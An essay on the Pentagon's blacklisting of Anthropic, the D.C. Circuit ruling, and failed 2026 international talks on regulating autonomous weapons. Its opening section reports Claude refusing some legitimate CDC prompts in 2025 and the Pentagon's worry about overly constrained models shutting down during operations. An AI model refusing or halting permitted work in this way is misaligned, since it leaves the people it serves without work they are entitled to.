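The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had criticised Hegseth's decision, while her two colleagues stressed how unpredictable AI models are (Bloomberg Government,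 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

According to Lin, nobody disputes that Anthropic can't access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A model's training could still make it refuse a request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon tests each model before using it and can check for refusals. Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's file to explain why those tests would not be enough. Unpredictability is a reason for caution about every supplier's model, so it does little to justify singling out one company.

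Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

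### Can a supplier's contract limit an army?

Anthropic's terms were a weak limit even while they were in force. The company could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its rules, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. The military also had other options. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and any army can download an open model and use it without a supplier who could object.

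A clause limiting autonomous weapons would have more force if every leading developer insisted on it. But competitors who agreed to refuse the Pentagon could face antitrust charges, as could publishers who agreed to block an AI developer.

The case against such clauses is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a software company's executives. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier embedded in military systems can't reasonably keep "a private veto over lawful operations". No commander would want to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack, but the under secretary said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction.

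Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A manufacturer that thinks its product will fail at a task also has good reason to say so in the contract. The two sides disagreed about who decides when Claude is ready for autonomous warfare. They might still have agreed about its present abilities, since a model too unreliable for that use should fail the directive's tests.

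Allowing "any lawful use" of AI leaves decisions about limits on autonomous weapons mostly to the Pentagon. The laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but the department sets the more detailed rules on autonomy in its own directive.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The main international talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Most supporters of a new treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

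The International Committee of the Red Cross has made one of the most detailed proposals. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only military objects, such as tanks. States would have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, keep the weapons away from civilians, and make sure a person could step in and switch them off.

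Where an autonomous weapon is used matters as much as which weapon it is. Suppose the patrol drone recognises nine tanks out of ten and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank. In a desert with ten tanks and no other traffic, it would attack nine tanks. On a highway with ten tanks and 900 civilian vehicles, it would also attack about nine civilian vehicles. A limit on where armies may send the drone would rule out the unacceptable use on the highway and still allow the acceptable one in the desert, whereas a ban on the drone would rule out both.

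| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough |
| United States | Existing law and national policies, with no new treaty |
| China | A ban on a narrow group of weapons, such as ones that nobody can stop after launch |
| India | A binding treaty is premature |
| Austria, Brazil and Mexico | A binding treaty |
| Red Cross | A binding treaty with the bans and limits described above |
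| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | A binding treaty that requires human control and bans weapons that target people |

China, like the campaigners, supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its ban would be narrower. It would apply only to weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that they can't be stopped. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would cover almost nothing that anyone plans to build.

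### How Russia blocked the word "negotiate"

The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva from November 16, 2026. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) said beforehand that they would consider what could form the basis of a future agreement. They had discussed the subject in Geneva earlier that autumn, according to *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026).

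The convention works by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but their number made no difference under the consensus rule.

The conference ended on the morning of Saturday, November 21. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to both American and Russian opposition.

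A mandate to negotiate a treaty would have committed the members to seek a binding agreement. Under the agreed text, a state can spend years discussing the instrument and then object to making it binding. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the result "an empty agreement".

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have stayed free of new rules without blocking the talks. It presumably also wanted to stop others from setting a standard that would make its weapons look illegitimate. Supporters of consensus can answer that a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the countries most likely to build them, and that consensus keeps those countries in the talks.

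### The route through the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can stop it from opening negotiations. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that led to informal talks on autonomous weapons in New York the following May. The United States joined Russia in voting against a further resolution in 2025.

The Arms Trade Treaty shows how states can get around a consensus rule. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

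The treaty banning nuclear weapons shows the weakness of this approach. The General Assembly opened those negotiations too, and 122 states adopted the text in 2017, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. An autonomous weapons treaty without the United States, Russia and China could have more effect, since it would bind many countries that buy or make drones. It might also influence countries that stayed out. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but it hardly used them for decades afterwards.

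### Does a ban have to come before deployment?

In Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, argues that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons technology and that delay puts civilians at risk. Collingridge's argument for acting early implies that a ban is easiest before armies have bought the weapons, trained with them and come to depend on them.

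It is already too late for an early ban on the broadest category of autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radar signals and dives onto their source, has been on the market since the 1990s. An early ban is still possible for weapons that few armies have fielded, such as drones that hunt for people without an operator.

Earlier treaties give the argument only limited support.

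| Weapon | Year of the ban | Already in wide use? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped from balloons | 1899 | No | The ban expired after five years; Germany and other powers did not accept its renewal |
| Shells that spread poison gas | 1899 | No | Both sides used gas in the First World War |
| Blinding laser weapons | 1995 | No | The ban has largely held |
| Chemical weapons | 1993 | Yes | Members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
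| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | Yes | More than 160 states joined; five European members have since left |

Two of the three early bans failed, while both of the later ones achieved a lot. This list is small and selective, but it shows that adopting a ban early is neither necessary for it to work nor enough to make it last.

Military value probably matters more. Aircraft and gas looked useful to generals in 1914, and the bans on them did not hold. A laser that blinds soldiers offered little that a rifle didn't, so armies gave up almost nothing when states agreed to ban such lasers in 1995. Autonomy is more like the aeroplane, because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is then much more useful than one that can't.

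Limits also work better if other countries can detect cheating. Inspectors can find a chemical factory or count the mines in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for a person's approval before attacking can look identical to one that doesn't. Its owner could also change one into the other with a software update. A ban only on autonomous weapons that target people would require armies to give up less than a general ban, but it would be just as hard to check.

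Even a successful treaty can lose members when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty required only six months' notice, and a country that had given up autonomous weapons under similar terms could leave just as quickly. If it already had drones, it might need only new software to use them as autonomous weapons.
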